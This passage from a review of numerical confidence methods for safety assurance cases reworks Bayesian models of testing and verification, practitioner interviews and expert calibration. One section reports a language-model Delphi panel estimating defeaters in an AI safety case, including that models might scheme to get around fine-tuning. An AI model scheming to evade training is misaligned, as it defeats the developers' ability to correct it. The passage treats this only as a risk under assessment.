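The methods agree when assessors trust the list but differ greatly when assessors do not. The difference comes from a judgment about how dangerous S would be if somebody had overlooked a hazard. Nešić and colleagues avoid that judgment by calculating only a lower limit on belief, and zero is the right choice for such a limit. But a lower limit can mislead people who use it to compare two arguments, because the argument with the smaller limit may deserve more confidence.

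In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of combined evidence, the claim is that the software contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging code that a fault could activate. Testing gives 95% confidence in this claim and static analysis gives 90%. The product of the doubts is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so together they give 99.5% confidence. Combining them relies on a side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, in which the assessors have 90% confidence. Multiplying the two confidence figures gives 0.995 × 0.9, or about 89.5%.

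Testing alone gave 95% confidence, and adding favourable evidence from static analysis lowered that figure by more than five percentage points. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low, which understates the effect here. Under this rule, static analysis raises the calculated confidence only if the assessors are more than 0.95 / 0.995, or about 95.5%, confident that the two methods are independent.

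Setting v to zero is the mistake. If the methods turn out not to be independent, the test results do not disappear. At worst, the static analysis covers only what the tests already cover, and confidence goes back to the higher of the two figures, 95%. If a failed side-claim means full overlap of this kind, the calculation is:

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905

Static analysis now raises confidence from 95% to about 99%. Less confidence in independence would shrink this gain but could never turn it into a loss.

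Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that their side-claim covers more than independence, since their diagram labels it "are these enough?" Suppose it also says that both methods examined the right version of the software. If that is false, neither result is much evidence, and a value of v near zero is reasonable. But testing alone depends on the same condition, so its figure would be 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%, and adding static analysis raises this to 89.5%. The figures follow the strength of the argument as long as assessors separate conditions the step needs, such as the right version, from conditions that only strengthen it, such as independence. The 2025 rule does not separate them, because it multiplies by both.

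## Whether assessors can supply the numbers

Even the right rule needs numbers as inputs. Engineers can sometimes get them by counting past failures, but most are an assessor's own degrees of belief. An assessor may give different answers to the same question from one week to the next, or may give the same wrong answer every time. An assessor who gives many claims a probability of 90% is well calibrated if about 90% of those claims turn out to be true.

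### Consistency and calibration

Cyra and Górski's experiment measured consistency. Its 31 participants were students in the last year of a master's degree in information technology who had attended a two-hour lecture on this type of argument. They worked in three groups, each with a different kind of argument step. In one kind, each premise supports part of the conclusion; in another, the conclusion needs every premise; and in the third, several separate arguments support the same conclusion.

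Each student received five short arguments and graded their conclusions. Graydon and Holloway summarise the grades as a five-point scale, but their appendix describes a four-level scale for the decision, from "rejectable" to "acceptable", and a six-level scale for confidence in that decision, from "lack of confidence" to "for sure".

A student's repeated grades typically differed by between 0.62 of a level, for decisions, and 1.03 levels, for confidence, depending on the kind of step. Each figure is about a fifth of the full range of its scale, since the decision scale has fewer levels. The method's answers differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 levels.

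No method could be expected to match the students much better than they matched themselves. Cyra and Górski tuned and tested their method on the same answers, so Graydon and Holloway suggest tuning it on part of the data and testing it on the rest. Another limitation is that the students were given grades for the premises or the separate arguments. They never had to turn a test report into a number, which an assessor of S would have to do first.

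Nair and colleagues' survey of safety experts is weaker evidence, partly because the experts had no data on accuracy. In addition, Graydon and Holloway point out that survey respondents sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want, and that the published papers describe no precautions against this.

Neither study compared anyone's judgments with the facts, but Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke did in a 1976 test of civil engineers. They asked seven well-known specialists how much extra soil would make an embankment on clay collapse, and had each give a range with an even chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. However, they were all predicting the same collapse, so one unusual embankment could have misled all of them.

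Assurance cases often need much more than 50% confidence, and calibration at high levels of confidence is very hard to check. In the calculation by Bishop and colleagues, an expert had to be 99.91% confident in a claim about S. Suppose an assessor gives 99.9% to many independent claims. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests, someone would have to check about 3,000 of them, and find them all true, before anyone could be 95% confident that the assessor is wrong on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such claims. No assessor has a record of that many checked claims without an error.

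### What practitioners do instead

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, recruiting them through their own professional contacts. All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had looked for defeaters, and nine had used checklists, often based on standards. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system.

Thirteen people had a negative opinion of numerical methods. Some doubted that the methods worked, and some thought a number with no basis was worse than no number because others would trust it. One expected a regulator who was told "86% confidence" to ask for proof. Another said that people may understand their engineering processes very well but be unable to express that understanding as a number. A third worried about what happens when two assessors disagree: "you put totally different numbers, and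 then who do we trust?"

Ten of the 19 said results were hard to interpret. If a calculation gives 0.82, a project manager still doesn't know whether to deploy the system, or whether raising the figure to 0.87 would be enough. Only six had used any kind of confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy, while 14 had used one to communicate with others involved.

Eleven of the 13 critics knew about numerical methods but had never used one on a real system. Of the two people who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why practitioners avoid numbers than of how accurate the numbers would be.

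Practitioners also had doubts about the alternatives. One thought that people relied too much on peer review, and others complained that they could not tell when to stop looking for defeaters. Still, when one participant's organisation first looked for defeaters in its safety cases, it found about 25 problems that it had missed in earlier releases, about 12 of which it could not easily fix.

The same participant was the only one with a positive opinion of numerical methods. In this person's experience, experts gave more useful answers when they started from an arbitrary figure and adjusted it. But the starting figure may skew the answer. Psychologists call this anchoring, and Barrett and colleagues include it in their checklist of biases that can distort a safety case.

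### How many judgments a case needs

Thirteen of the 19 practitioners also named extra work as a barrier. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Simon Diemert and Jens Weber estimate how much work three methods would take. They model a case with about 350 claims and items of evidence, roughly the average size of six published arguments. One of the three, their own method Certus, lets assessors choose among nine verbal levels of belief instead of entering probabilities.

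The table shows their estimates. The columns for typical use assume that software fills in default settings for four out of five steps, and the last column assumes no defaults.

| Method | Decisions in typical use | Hours in typical use | Decisions without defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 |
| Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 971 |
| A Dempster–Shafer method | 735 | 26 | 1,716 |

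Fourteen hours for the Bayesian network is very little for a safety-critical system, and Diemert and Weber chose the times behind it by intuition. They allowed five minutes for each judgment about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step, and they call the results rough illustrations. The 132 judgments about evidence account for 11 of the 14 hours. An hour is not excessive for reading a test report and deciding whether it justifies 95% or 99%, and if each judgment took that long, the total would be about 135 hours.

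Their figure for the hours Certus would take without defaults also seems wrong. They give 270, but their own assumptions lead to about 94. This does not affect the estimates for typical use.

A project in the 1990s shows what some of these decisions involve. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998), in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, built a network of 28 variables to judge whether the specification of a nuclear plant's safety computer was adequate. One variable was how well the design process had gone, which could be "unsatisfactory", "OK" or "good". It depended on five others:

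- the quality of the requirements (three levels)
- the past competence of the designers (three levels)
- the complexity of the problem (three levels)
- whether the project had adequate resources (yes or no)
- whether following design guidelines had brought a real advantage (yes or no)

These can combine in 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 ways. Each combination needs a probability for each of the three outcomes, and since the three must add up to 1, the expert has to supply only two. The table for this one variable therefore needs 216 numbers. They must also be consistent with each other. For example, better designers must never make a good result less likely.

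The expert considered resources and guidelines the least important of the five, so the researchers shortened the task by assuming the best case for both and asking only about the 27 combinations of the other three. They then used a formula to lower the probabilities of "OK" and "good" when resources or guidelines fell short.

For example, suppose the expert gives 10% to "unsatisfactory", 50% to "OK" and 40% to "good" for average designers with a complex problem and adequate resources. If resources are inadequate, the formula reduces the last two figures by 40%, to 30% and 24%. The probability of "unsatisfactory" rises to 46%.

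The shortcut reduced the numbers needed from 216 to 54, plus a small table of reductions, but it also determined part of the answer. Littlewood and colleagues describe their choice of formula as "somewhat arbitrary", because other formulas would also have worsened the outlook in a reasonable way.

They asked whether the expert had really held such precise beliefs beforehand or had produced the numbers only because the method required them. They thought the latter likely wherever there was no physical law or large body of data to rely on. They thought the expert would usually be undecided among a range of similar figures, so it was important to find out which conclusions held across the whole range. They also thought several experts were unlikely to agree on all the details. Even so, building the network had helped their expert question and analyse his own criteria.

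### Linda and the positive test

There is a more basic worry that people are simply bad at judging probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss two well-known examples. In the first, people read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then have to say which of these claims is more probable:

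- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

Most people choose the feminist bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a more recent interpretation, that people evolved to weigh evidence and answer the question of which claim it supports more. An example with invented numbers shows that this makes sense. Suppose that before reading the description, people give a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 20% chance that she is an active feminist if she is a bank teller. The description does not affect the first figure but raises the second to 80%.

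| Claim | Probability before the description | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| Linda is a bank teller | 5% | 5% |
| Linda is a feminist bank teller | 1% | 4% |

The description quadrupled the probability of the longer claim and left the probability of the shorter one unchanged. People who choose the longer claim are right about which claim gained support, but the shorter claim is still more probable.

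The other example is a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. One person in 100 has the disease. Among 1,000 people, all ten with the disease test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 without it. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 10 in 109 chance of having the disease, or about 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the average answer people give is 85%.

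Psychologists say that people ignore how rare the disease is, which they call the base-rate fallacy. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people again report the strength of the evidence. A positive result makes the disease about nine times more likely, and people may express this with a large number. This explanation is less convincing than the one for Linda, because strong support for a claim does not correspond to any particular probability, such as 85%.

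Even if Bloomfield and Rushby are right about both examples, an assessor may still supply the wrong probability. Suppose that only 1% of programs as complex as the software of S are free of critical faults, and that all of these pass a test campaign, as do 10% of the rest. If the software passes, confidence that it is free of critical faults should be about 9%. An assessor who writes 85% because the tests were demanding has recorded 15% doubt instead of 91%, and the 85% will be used as a probability in every later step of the calculation.

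The same thing can happen with detailed claims. "An experienced team checked the software and it has no critical faults" may sound more believable than "the software has no critical faults", although it can't be more probable. If an assessor gives the first claim a higher probability because they were weighing evidence, the number is still wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. They want assessors to say whether they are judging probability or support, and to use Bayes' rule in cases like the medical test. They also require support for every part of a compound claim, so the description of Linda would not be good enough evidence for the longer claim in an assurance case.

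Their interpretation is more useful as advice on what to ask. If people are good at weighing evidence, an assessor can estimate how likely the test results would be with and without a fault, and leave Bayes' rule to produce the probability. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a way to check the answers, which relies on the fact that two ratios must be equal:

P(C | E) / P(C) = P(E | C) / P(E)

In the first example of Bayes' rule, passing the tests raised confidence in the software of S from 80% to 94%, a ratio of about 1.18. Dividing the chance that fault-free software would pass (100%) by the overall chance of passing (85%) gives the same ratio, as Bayes' rule requires. If an assessor agrees with the 80% and the 94% but thinks the overall chance of passing was 95%, the second ratio is only about 1.05, so at least one of the answers must change.

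This check finds contradictions, but an assessor's probabilities can be consistent even if the initial 80% is wrong. Doctors can look up how common a disease is, but few organisations have collected similar records of how often software is fault-free, as Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledged.

### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues tried to get probabilities from a language model instead of people. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. For their panel, they assigned 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 40 roles, such as economist, policy analyst and futurist, and set the model to give varied answers.

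The panel answered each question up to five times and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

To validate the panel, Barrett and colleagues used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions all appeared after the model's training data ended in October 2023, and their outcomes were known by the time of the experiment. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the website's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent news.

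This is encouraging, but good calibration does not show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide which events to prepare for. The panel's estimates were less extreme than the human forecasters', so it matters whether the panel can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

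Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the safety case for an AI system. The panel gave between 62% and 73% for seven of them, including 67% for the defeater that developers have reasons to avoid shutting a system down. It gave 19% for the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning (further training). When the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times, the standard deviation for each defeater was only four to seven percentage points.

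They present this reproducibility as an advantage over human experts, whose answers can vary widely. But a panel can give similar answers every time and still make the same error every time. All 50 members were the same model with the same training, so calling one an economist and another a futurist gave neither any information that the other lacked. If the training data led the model to overestimate a risk, most of the panel would probably overestimate it too, and so would the next panel. A newer, more capable model might make smaller errors, but 50 copies of it would still share them.

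The procedure also encourages agreement. Panel members see one another's answers before revising their own, and the average gives more weight to those who change their answers least, whether or not they are right.

The questions about defeaters also differ from those used for validation. Metaculus questions have a deadline and a definite outcome, but "Aggregated scores miss real capabilities", another of the eight defeaters, has neither, so nobody can check later whether 68% was a good estimate.

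*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports a more recent attempt to estimate risks with panels of language models. The panels' accuracy depended on the information in the briefing. The spread of answers within a panel showed where disagreement was greatest but not how large it was, and discussion between rounds narrowed the spread further. The paper therefore recommends judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by the disagreement between different models. Barrett and colleagues' experiment repeated the task ten times with a single model, so it could not reveal disagreement between models.

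*Scalable Delphi* also found that researchers can easily rerun a panel when the evidence changes or a question proves unclear. In one case, rewording a question about ransoms resolved a gap between estimates. But the quantities of interest had no known true values, so the researchers had to evaluate the panel's estimates by using substitute tasks, checking whether the estimates responded sensibly to new evidence, and comparing them with those of human experts. Agreement with experts is reassuring only to the extent that the experts are well calibrated.

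## Two what-if experiments worked through

A what-if experiment can be useful even when assessors cannot supply reliable probabilities, but the arithmetic must be correct and someone has to find out which inputs produce the result. Two published experiments on software testing show how much this matters. One uses invented numbers, and the other uses letters that can stand for any numbers.

### Tests judged by a doubtful oracle

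Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, built a small Bayesian network to assess whether passing tests shows that software is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby use it again in their 2025 report. The main worry is that developers derive both the software and the test oracle from the same specification, so one mistake can affect both. If the specification for S gives the wrong shutdown temperature, the programmers may build it in and the oracle may check for it. The software then passes its tests even though it is dangerous.

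The network has five variables, each with two possible values.

| Variable | Depends on | Assumed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: correct or incorrect | Nothing | 99% correct |
| Testability of the specification: high or low | Specification | High for 95% of correct specifications and 20% of incorrect ones |
| Software: correct or faulty | Specification | Correct 99% of the time if the specification is correct, 50% if not |
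| Oracle: correct or bad | Specification and testability | See below |
| Tests: pass or fail | Software and oracle | See below |

"Correct" software does what its users actually need, which is why it can be correct even if the specification is not. A specification has high testability if tests based on it are likely to reveal whether it is right. The chance that the oracle is correct is:

| | High testability | Low testability |
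|---|---|---|
| Correct specification | 99% | 70% |
| Incorrect specification | 2% | 1% |

The chance that the software passes its tests is:

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct software | 100% | 50% |
| Faulty software | 5% | 30% |

Bloomfield and Rushby enter all this into the program Hugin, which recalculates every probability when the user fixes one variable. When they assume that the software is faulty and leave testability unknown, the software has a 33.07% chance of passing. When they also require high testability before testing starts, the chance drops to 13.33%. They conclude that testing without this check is rather poor evidence, partly because the oracle is of low quality. They suggest that similar reasoning may lie behind some objectives in DO-178C, such as ensuring that each low-level requirement can be verified.

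### An error in the published figures

The figure of 33.07% cannot follow from these tables. Faulty software passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one, so its overall chance of passing must lie between 5% and 30%.

The correct figure is easy to work out for 10,000 imaginary systems:

1. The specification is correct for 9,900 systems and incorrect for 100.
2. The software is faulty in 1% of the 9,900 and half of the 100, which makes 99 + 50 = 149 faulty systems.
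3. Averaged over high and low testability, the oracle is bad for 2.45% of the 99 and 98.8% of the 50. About 52 of the 149 faulty systems therefore have a bad oracle, and 97 have a correct one.
4. Of the faulty systems, 5% of the 97 and 30% of the 52 pass their tests, which is about 20 systems.

The chance that faulty software passes is therefore about 20.4 / 149, or 13.7%.

Requiring high testability keeps 95% of the 99 faulty systems with a correct specification and 20% of the 50 with an incorrect one, or about 104 in all. Only about 11 of these have a bad oracle. About eight of the 104 (7.6%) pass.

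Changing only the 30% in the last table to 30/35, or 85.7%, reproduces all eight probabilities that Rushby published, to the last digit. Somebody may have typed 30 for "pass" and 5 instead of 70 for "fail", and the program may then have rescaled the two to add up to 100%.

| | Published: testability unknown | Published: high testability | From the printed tables: unknown | From the printed tables: high |
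|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that faulty software passes | 33.07% | 13.33% | 13.7% | 7.6% |
| Chance that correct software passes | 98.53% | 99.45% | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Confidence in the software after a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% | 99.79% | 99.91% |
| Confidence in the software after a fail | 59.21% | 36.33% | 53.0% | 34.9% |

The wrong figures first appear in the November 2015 paper, and the 2025 report repeats them. Rushby's longer report of July 2015 has the same table of test results but no calculated figures.

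The error affects the conclusion that testing is poor evidence. Rushby measures the strength of the evidence by taking the chance that correct software passes, subtracting the chance that faulty software passes, and dividing by the sum of the two. This measure, by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is 0 for worthless evidence and 1 for conclusive evidence in favour. Rushby reports that the testability check raises it from 0.49 to 0.76. Calculated from the printed tables, it is already 0.76 without the check and rises to 0.86 with it.

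### Varying the doubtful input

Nobody needs to know the intended value to find out how much it matters. Let b be the chance that a bad oracle passes faulty software. Of the faulty systems, 34.8% have a bad oracle if testability is unknown, and 10.3% do if it is high. The chance that faulty software passes is therefore:

without the check: 0.652 × 0.05 + 0.348b ≈ 0.033 + 0.348b

with the check: 0.897 × 0.05 + 0.103b ≈ 0.045 + 0.103b

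| Value of b | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 13.7% | 7.6% |
| 85.7% | 33.1% | 13.3% |
| 100% | 38.0% | 14.8% |

The two results are equal when b is 5%, because a bad oracle then passes faulty software as often as a correct one does. The check helps when b is above 5%, as it should be, since a bad oracle should let more faults through than a correct one. The conclusion that the check helps therefore holds despite the error, but the size of the benefit changes. The check lowers the chance by about 20 percentage points in the published version and by six with the printed tables.

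It is not obvious which value is more realistic. At 85.7%, a bad oracle passes faulty software more often than correct software, which it passes half the time. This makes sense if the oracle and the software share a mistake about the shutdown temperature, because the oracle will then pass the faulty software and fail correct software. It would be strange if the oracle made mistakes at random.

The network's assumption that only 20% of incorrect specifications have high testability matters more than b. Because of this assumption, the check works mainly by removing systems with incorrect specifications, which make up 49 of the 52 faulty systems with a bad oracle. The assumption is doubtful because an incorrect specification can be very easy to test, such as "Shut down at 400 degrees" when the coolant becomes dangerous at 350. If incorrect specifications had high testability as often as correct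 ones, 95% of the time, then with b at 30% the check would lower the chance that faulty software passes only from 13.6% to 13.4%.

This also qualifies a conclusion in the July 2015 report, where Rushby writes that the check is valuable only if it significantly affects whether the oracle is correct. In the later network, the check's direct effect on the oracle hardly matters. If testability affected the oracle only by indicating whether the specification was correct, the check would still reduce the chance from 13.7% to 7.9%, compared with 7.6% in the full network.

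The check also holds back some systems with correct software, which the published percentages don't show. Of the 10,000 imaginary systems, 9,851 have correct software, and the check holds back about 530 of them because their specifications have low testability. It also reduces the number of faulty systems that pass from 20 to eight. This may be a good trade-off for a reactor, especially if developers only have to rewrite the specification, but it would be a poor one for a video game.

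The network also helps interpret failed tests. If testability is unknown, a failed test means a 66% chance that the oracle is bad and a 47% chance that the software is faulty. (The two add up to more than 100% because both can be true.) If testability is high, the figures are 40% and 65%. Engineers investigating a failure should therefore suspect the oracle first when testability is unknown and the software first when it is high. This conclusion holds whether b is 30% or 85.7%.

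Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar improvement to the ordinary argument, which averages confidence in the tests, the specification and the oracle. Adding reviews of the oracle and an assessment of testability raises confidence in the oracle from 92% to 98% and the average from 96% to 98%. The average also shows that the oracle is the weak point, but nobody could use it to work out what a failed test means.

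Rushby wanted the experiment to clarify how the variables are related and which evidence to collect, not to give realistic figures. By that standard, it partly succeeds, because it draws attention to the oracle, which the original argument assumed to be correct. But a reader who sees only 33.07% and 13.33% would credit the testability check with a benefit that comes almost entirely from the assumption that incorrect specifications are hard to test.

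### Two lines of evidence

Rushby adapted the network from one in Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007). Littlewood and Wright wanted to know how much confidence an assessor gains by supporting a claim with two different arguments. A British defence standard, for example, had suggested combining statistical testing with a logical proof that the software is correct. They asked whether a second argument helps in the same way as backup equipment. If S has two shutdown channels and either one can stop the reactor, S is at least as reliable as the better channel.

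The claim in their model is that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One argument relies on n tests without a failure. The other relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. Littlewood and Wright assume the following:

- With a correct oracle, software that fails on a fraction s of demands gets through all the tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ.
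- A bad oracle never reports a failure.
- Verification against an incorrect specification always succeeds.
- Verification against a correct specification wrongly rejects perfect software with probability α and wrongly accepts imperfect software with probability ξ.
- The software may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. If it is not, its failure rate follows a curve whose shape depends on whether the specification is correct.

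The assumptions about bad oracles and incorrect specifications are deliberately pessimistic. The assessor must also give probabilities that the specification and the oracle are both correct, that only one is, and that neither is. The model needs twelve independent inputs in total. Littlewood and Wright leave these as symbols and derive a formula for the doubt that remains when both the tests and the verification succeed.

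The full formula is long, but it becomes manageable if verification against a correct specification never makes a mistake, so that α and ξ are both zero:

doubt = (1 − q)(v × d + w × m × e) / [r × p + (v + w) × q + (1 − q)(v + w × m)]

The letters stand for these probabilities:

- r: the specification is correct
- v: the specification is incorrect and the oracle is bad
- w: the specification is incorrect but the oracle is correct
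- p and q: the software is perfect, given a correct specification (p) or an incorrect one (q)
- m: imperfect software built from an incorrect specification gets through the tests with a correct oracle
- d and e: such software misses the target of one in 1,000, before any tests (d) or after getting through them (e)

The denominator is the probability that the software passes both the tests and the verification. The numerator is the probability that it passes both and still misses the target.

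In one example, Littlewood and Wright set r to 0.8, p to 0.5 and q to 0.2, with 4,602 tests. This makes m about 0.178, d about 0.368 and e about 0.004. The remaining 20% is the probability that the specification is incorrect, and it is split between v and w. If an incorrect specification always comes with a bad oracle, v is 0.2, w is zero and the doubt is 9.8%. If it never does, the doubt is 0.022%, more than 400 times smaller. The assessor is 80% confident in the specification in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how likely the oracle is to be bad when the specification is wrong.

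The formula also shows that an assessor who accepts its assumptions doesn't need to judge how often the oracle is bad when the specification is correct. It contains r but not this frequency, because only perfect software can pass an infallible verification against a correct specification, and testing can't improve perfect software. A numerical experiment might suggest that this frequency doesn't matter if somebody happened to vary it, but the formula proves it for every value of the other inputs.

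### How much a second argument adds

In a more realistic example, verification against a correct specification makes each kind of mistake 10% of the time. The assessor gives a 70% chance that the specification and oracle are both correct, and a 10% chance each that only the oracle is incorrect, that only the specification is incorrect, and that both are incorrect. The remaining inputs stay the same, and imperfect software has the same range of failure rates whether or not the specification is correct.

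| Evidence | Doubt about the claim |
|---|---|
| Verification alone | 12% |
| Tests alone | 7.4% |
| Both | 6.2% |

If the two arguments were independent, an assessor could multiply their doubts and get about 0.9%. The actual doubt is almost seven times as high, because a system with an incorrect specification and a bad oracle passes both testing and verification. Verification removes only about a sixth of the doubt that remains after testing.

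Littlewood and Wright also give an example in which a second argument is much more helpful. The doubt is about 12% with either argument alone and 4.5% with both. Their abstract calls the example "reasonably plausible" and says that doubt falls to a third of its original level. But this example contains an error too. They describe a positive association between the specification and the oracle, so that one is more likely to be right if the other is. The probabilities they print have the opposite association:

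| | Printed | With the association they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 25% | 40% |
| Only the oracle bad | 40% | 25% |
| Only the specification incorrect | 25% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 25% |
| Doubt after tests and verification | 4.5% | 9.1% |

In the printed version, the oracle is bad 62% of the time when the specification is correct but only 29% of the time when the specification is incorrect. It is hard to think of a project where a mistake in the specification would improve the oracle. If the association is reversed, the second argument removes roughly a quarter of the doubt instead of almost two-thirds.

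### When good results lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright found that, surprisingly, a good result can make a claim less believable. They searched by computer for inputs that have this effect. In one example, an assessor is 99.6% confident that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. After the software runs 17,921 tests without failing, the assessor's confidence drops to 66.8%.

The assessor's initial beliefs explain why. If the specification is correct, the software probably fails on about one demand in 2,500. That failure rate comfortably meets the target, but should still produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests. If the specification is incorrect, the software probably fails on about a third of all demands. The table, calculated from Littlewood and Wright's figures, shows how passing every test changes the assessor's beliefs.

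| Specification and oracle | Belief before the tests | Chance of no reported failures | Belief after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 99.42% | 0.66% | 53.4% |
| Only the oracle bad | 0.16% | 100% | 13.3% |
| Only the specification incorrect | 0.01% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| Both wrong | 0.41% | 100% | 33.3% |

The assessor is right to worry about a test record with no failures. Seven failures would have fitted the assessor's expectations, but seeing none suggests that the oracle cannot detect failures. In this example, a bad oracle usually comes with an incorrect specification, which usually means terrible software.

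By Bayes' rule, a result lowers confidence whenever it is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. In Littlewood and Wright's model, tests without a failure can lower confidence only if three conditions hold. Even acceptable software must be likely to fail at least once, there must be another possible explanation for the perfect record, such as a bad oracle, and that explanation must be linked to bad software. If the oracle's errors were independent of the software's quality, better software would always be at least as likely to pass, so a perfect record could not lower confidence.

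This also explains what Littlewood and Wright manage to prove. Suppose the claim is that the software is perfect, rather than that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Perfect software always passes in their model, so "perfect" and "perfect and passes" describe the same systems. Therefore:

P(perfect | passes) = P(perfect) / P(passes) ≥ P(perfect)

Dividing by a probability can never make a number smaller, so passing the tests can never lower confidence in perfection. The same proof works if verification has already succeeded, but it does not cover the effect of adding verification, because verification sometimes rejects perfect software. The proof also would not work with Rushby's bad oracle, which fails correct software half the time.

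For the weaker claim of one failure in 1,000, verification can undo much of what tests have achieved, even when each kind of evidence would raise confidence by itself. Littlewood and Wright give this example:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Verification alone | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Adding a successful verification to the tests raises the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. Littlewood and Wright explain that the tests have already made the assessor more suspicious of the oracle, and therefore of the specification. The tests do this only slightly, raising doubt about the specification from 0.034% to 0.042%. The successful verification has a much larger effect, raising that doubt to 3.7%. The assessor gives the software only about a 1% chance of being perfect if the specification is correct, and verification against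 a correct specification almost never accepts imperfect software, so the assessor would have expected the verification to fail.

Littlewood and Wright looked for the opposite case, where verification raises confidence and tests then lower it, and found none. They suspect that it cannot occur in their model. They did find a case where tests are almost useless as a second argument. In that case, tests alone raise confidence from 59% to 71%, but when verification has already raised it to 67.018%, the same tests add less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

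They take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these. Some of the examples look artificial, with an assessor who is 99.97% sure of the specification but almost certain that the software has faults. But the effect also occurs with less extreme numbers. In the example where verification reduced the doubt from 7.4% to 6.2%, the assessor is 80% confident in the specification and 80% confident in the oracle. If the two are always right or wrong together, adding verification raises the doubt from 8.8% after the tests to 10.4%.

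Nearly all the doubt that remains after the tests concerns systems with an incorrect specification and a bad oracle. Verification accepts all of these, but it rejects about 22% of the systems that have a correct specification and have passed their tests, almost all of which meet the target. The first group therefore makes up a larger share of the systems that remain after verification.

In this example, verification does harm if an incorrect specification makes the oracle bad more than about 70% of the time. Littlewood and Wright wonder whether such a strong link is implausible, but Rushby's network uses 98% or 99%. The pessimistic assumption about verification is easier to question. If verification rejected more than about 22% of incorrect specifications, it would reduce the doubt even if the specification and oracle were always wrong together.

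This is a problem for anyone who judges the two kinds of evidence separately. In the November 2015 paper, Rushby prefers to evaluate testing and verification one at a time and then combine them in a logical argument. Each could pass its own evaluation, yet the pair could deserve less confidence than the tests alone. In the 2017 lectures, Rushby recommends weighing evidence together when it has dependencies, which is safer. Littlewood and Wright point out that nobody can build the combined model just by joining the two separate ones, since neither includes the link between doubts about the testing and doubts about the verification.

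### What numbers and letters reveal

Numbers make an experiment quick to run and easy to follow. Anyone with a calculator can trace 149 faulty systems through Rushby's tables, and an assessor can add variables without solving anything. But each run covers only one set of inputs. A result such as 33.07% also looks reasonable by itself, which may be why the error lasted so long.

A formula covers all the inputs at once, so it can show that one of them makes no difference, that a check helps only above a certain value, or that a result can never lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright regard their findings as "a strong warning against a naive trust" in purely numerical results. Their simple model surprised them, because they had expected it to be easy to understand.

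They go further and say that only the fully analytical treatment gives such insights. Their own work does not quite support this. They found the reversals by numerical search and explained them by looking at how particular probabilities changed. The formula has 13 inputs, including the target failure rate, and few people could see from it alone that good evidence can do harm. Even with the formula, they substituted probabilities with the wrong association. They also had to simplify the problem to derive the formula, for example by treating a specification as either entirely correct or incorrect.

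Assessors can often get most of the benefit by keeping the numbers and replacing only the most doubtful one with a letter. In Rushby's network, replacing one number with b is enough to show when the testability check helps. Doing this would also have exposed the error, because 0.033 + 0.348b equals 33% only if b is about 86%.

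## When a what-if experiment is informative

Replacing one doubtful number with a letter was enough to show when the testability check in Rushby's network helps. Many what-if experiments reveal much less. Someone can change an input, watch confidence in the top claim move from 94% to 91%, and learn only that the inputs affect the result. An experiment is informative if it meets six conditions:

1. The finding is a direction, a ranking or a crossing point that holds over the whole plausible range of the inputs.
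2. There is a reason for that range.
3. The inputs vary together, not just one at a time.
4. The structure of the argument and the combining rule vary too.
5. At least one possible result would change what people do next.
6. Other people can repeat the calculation.

### Predicting and exploring

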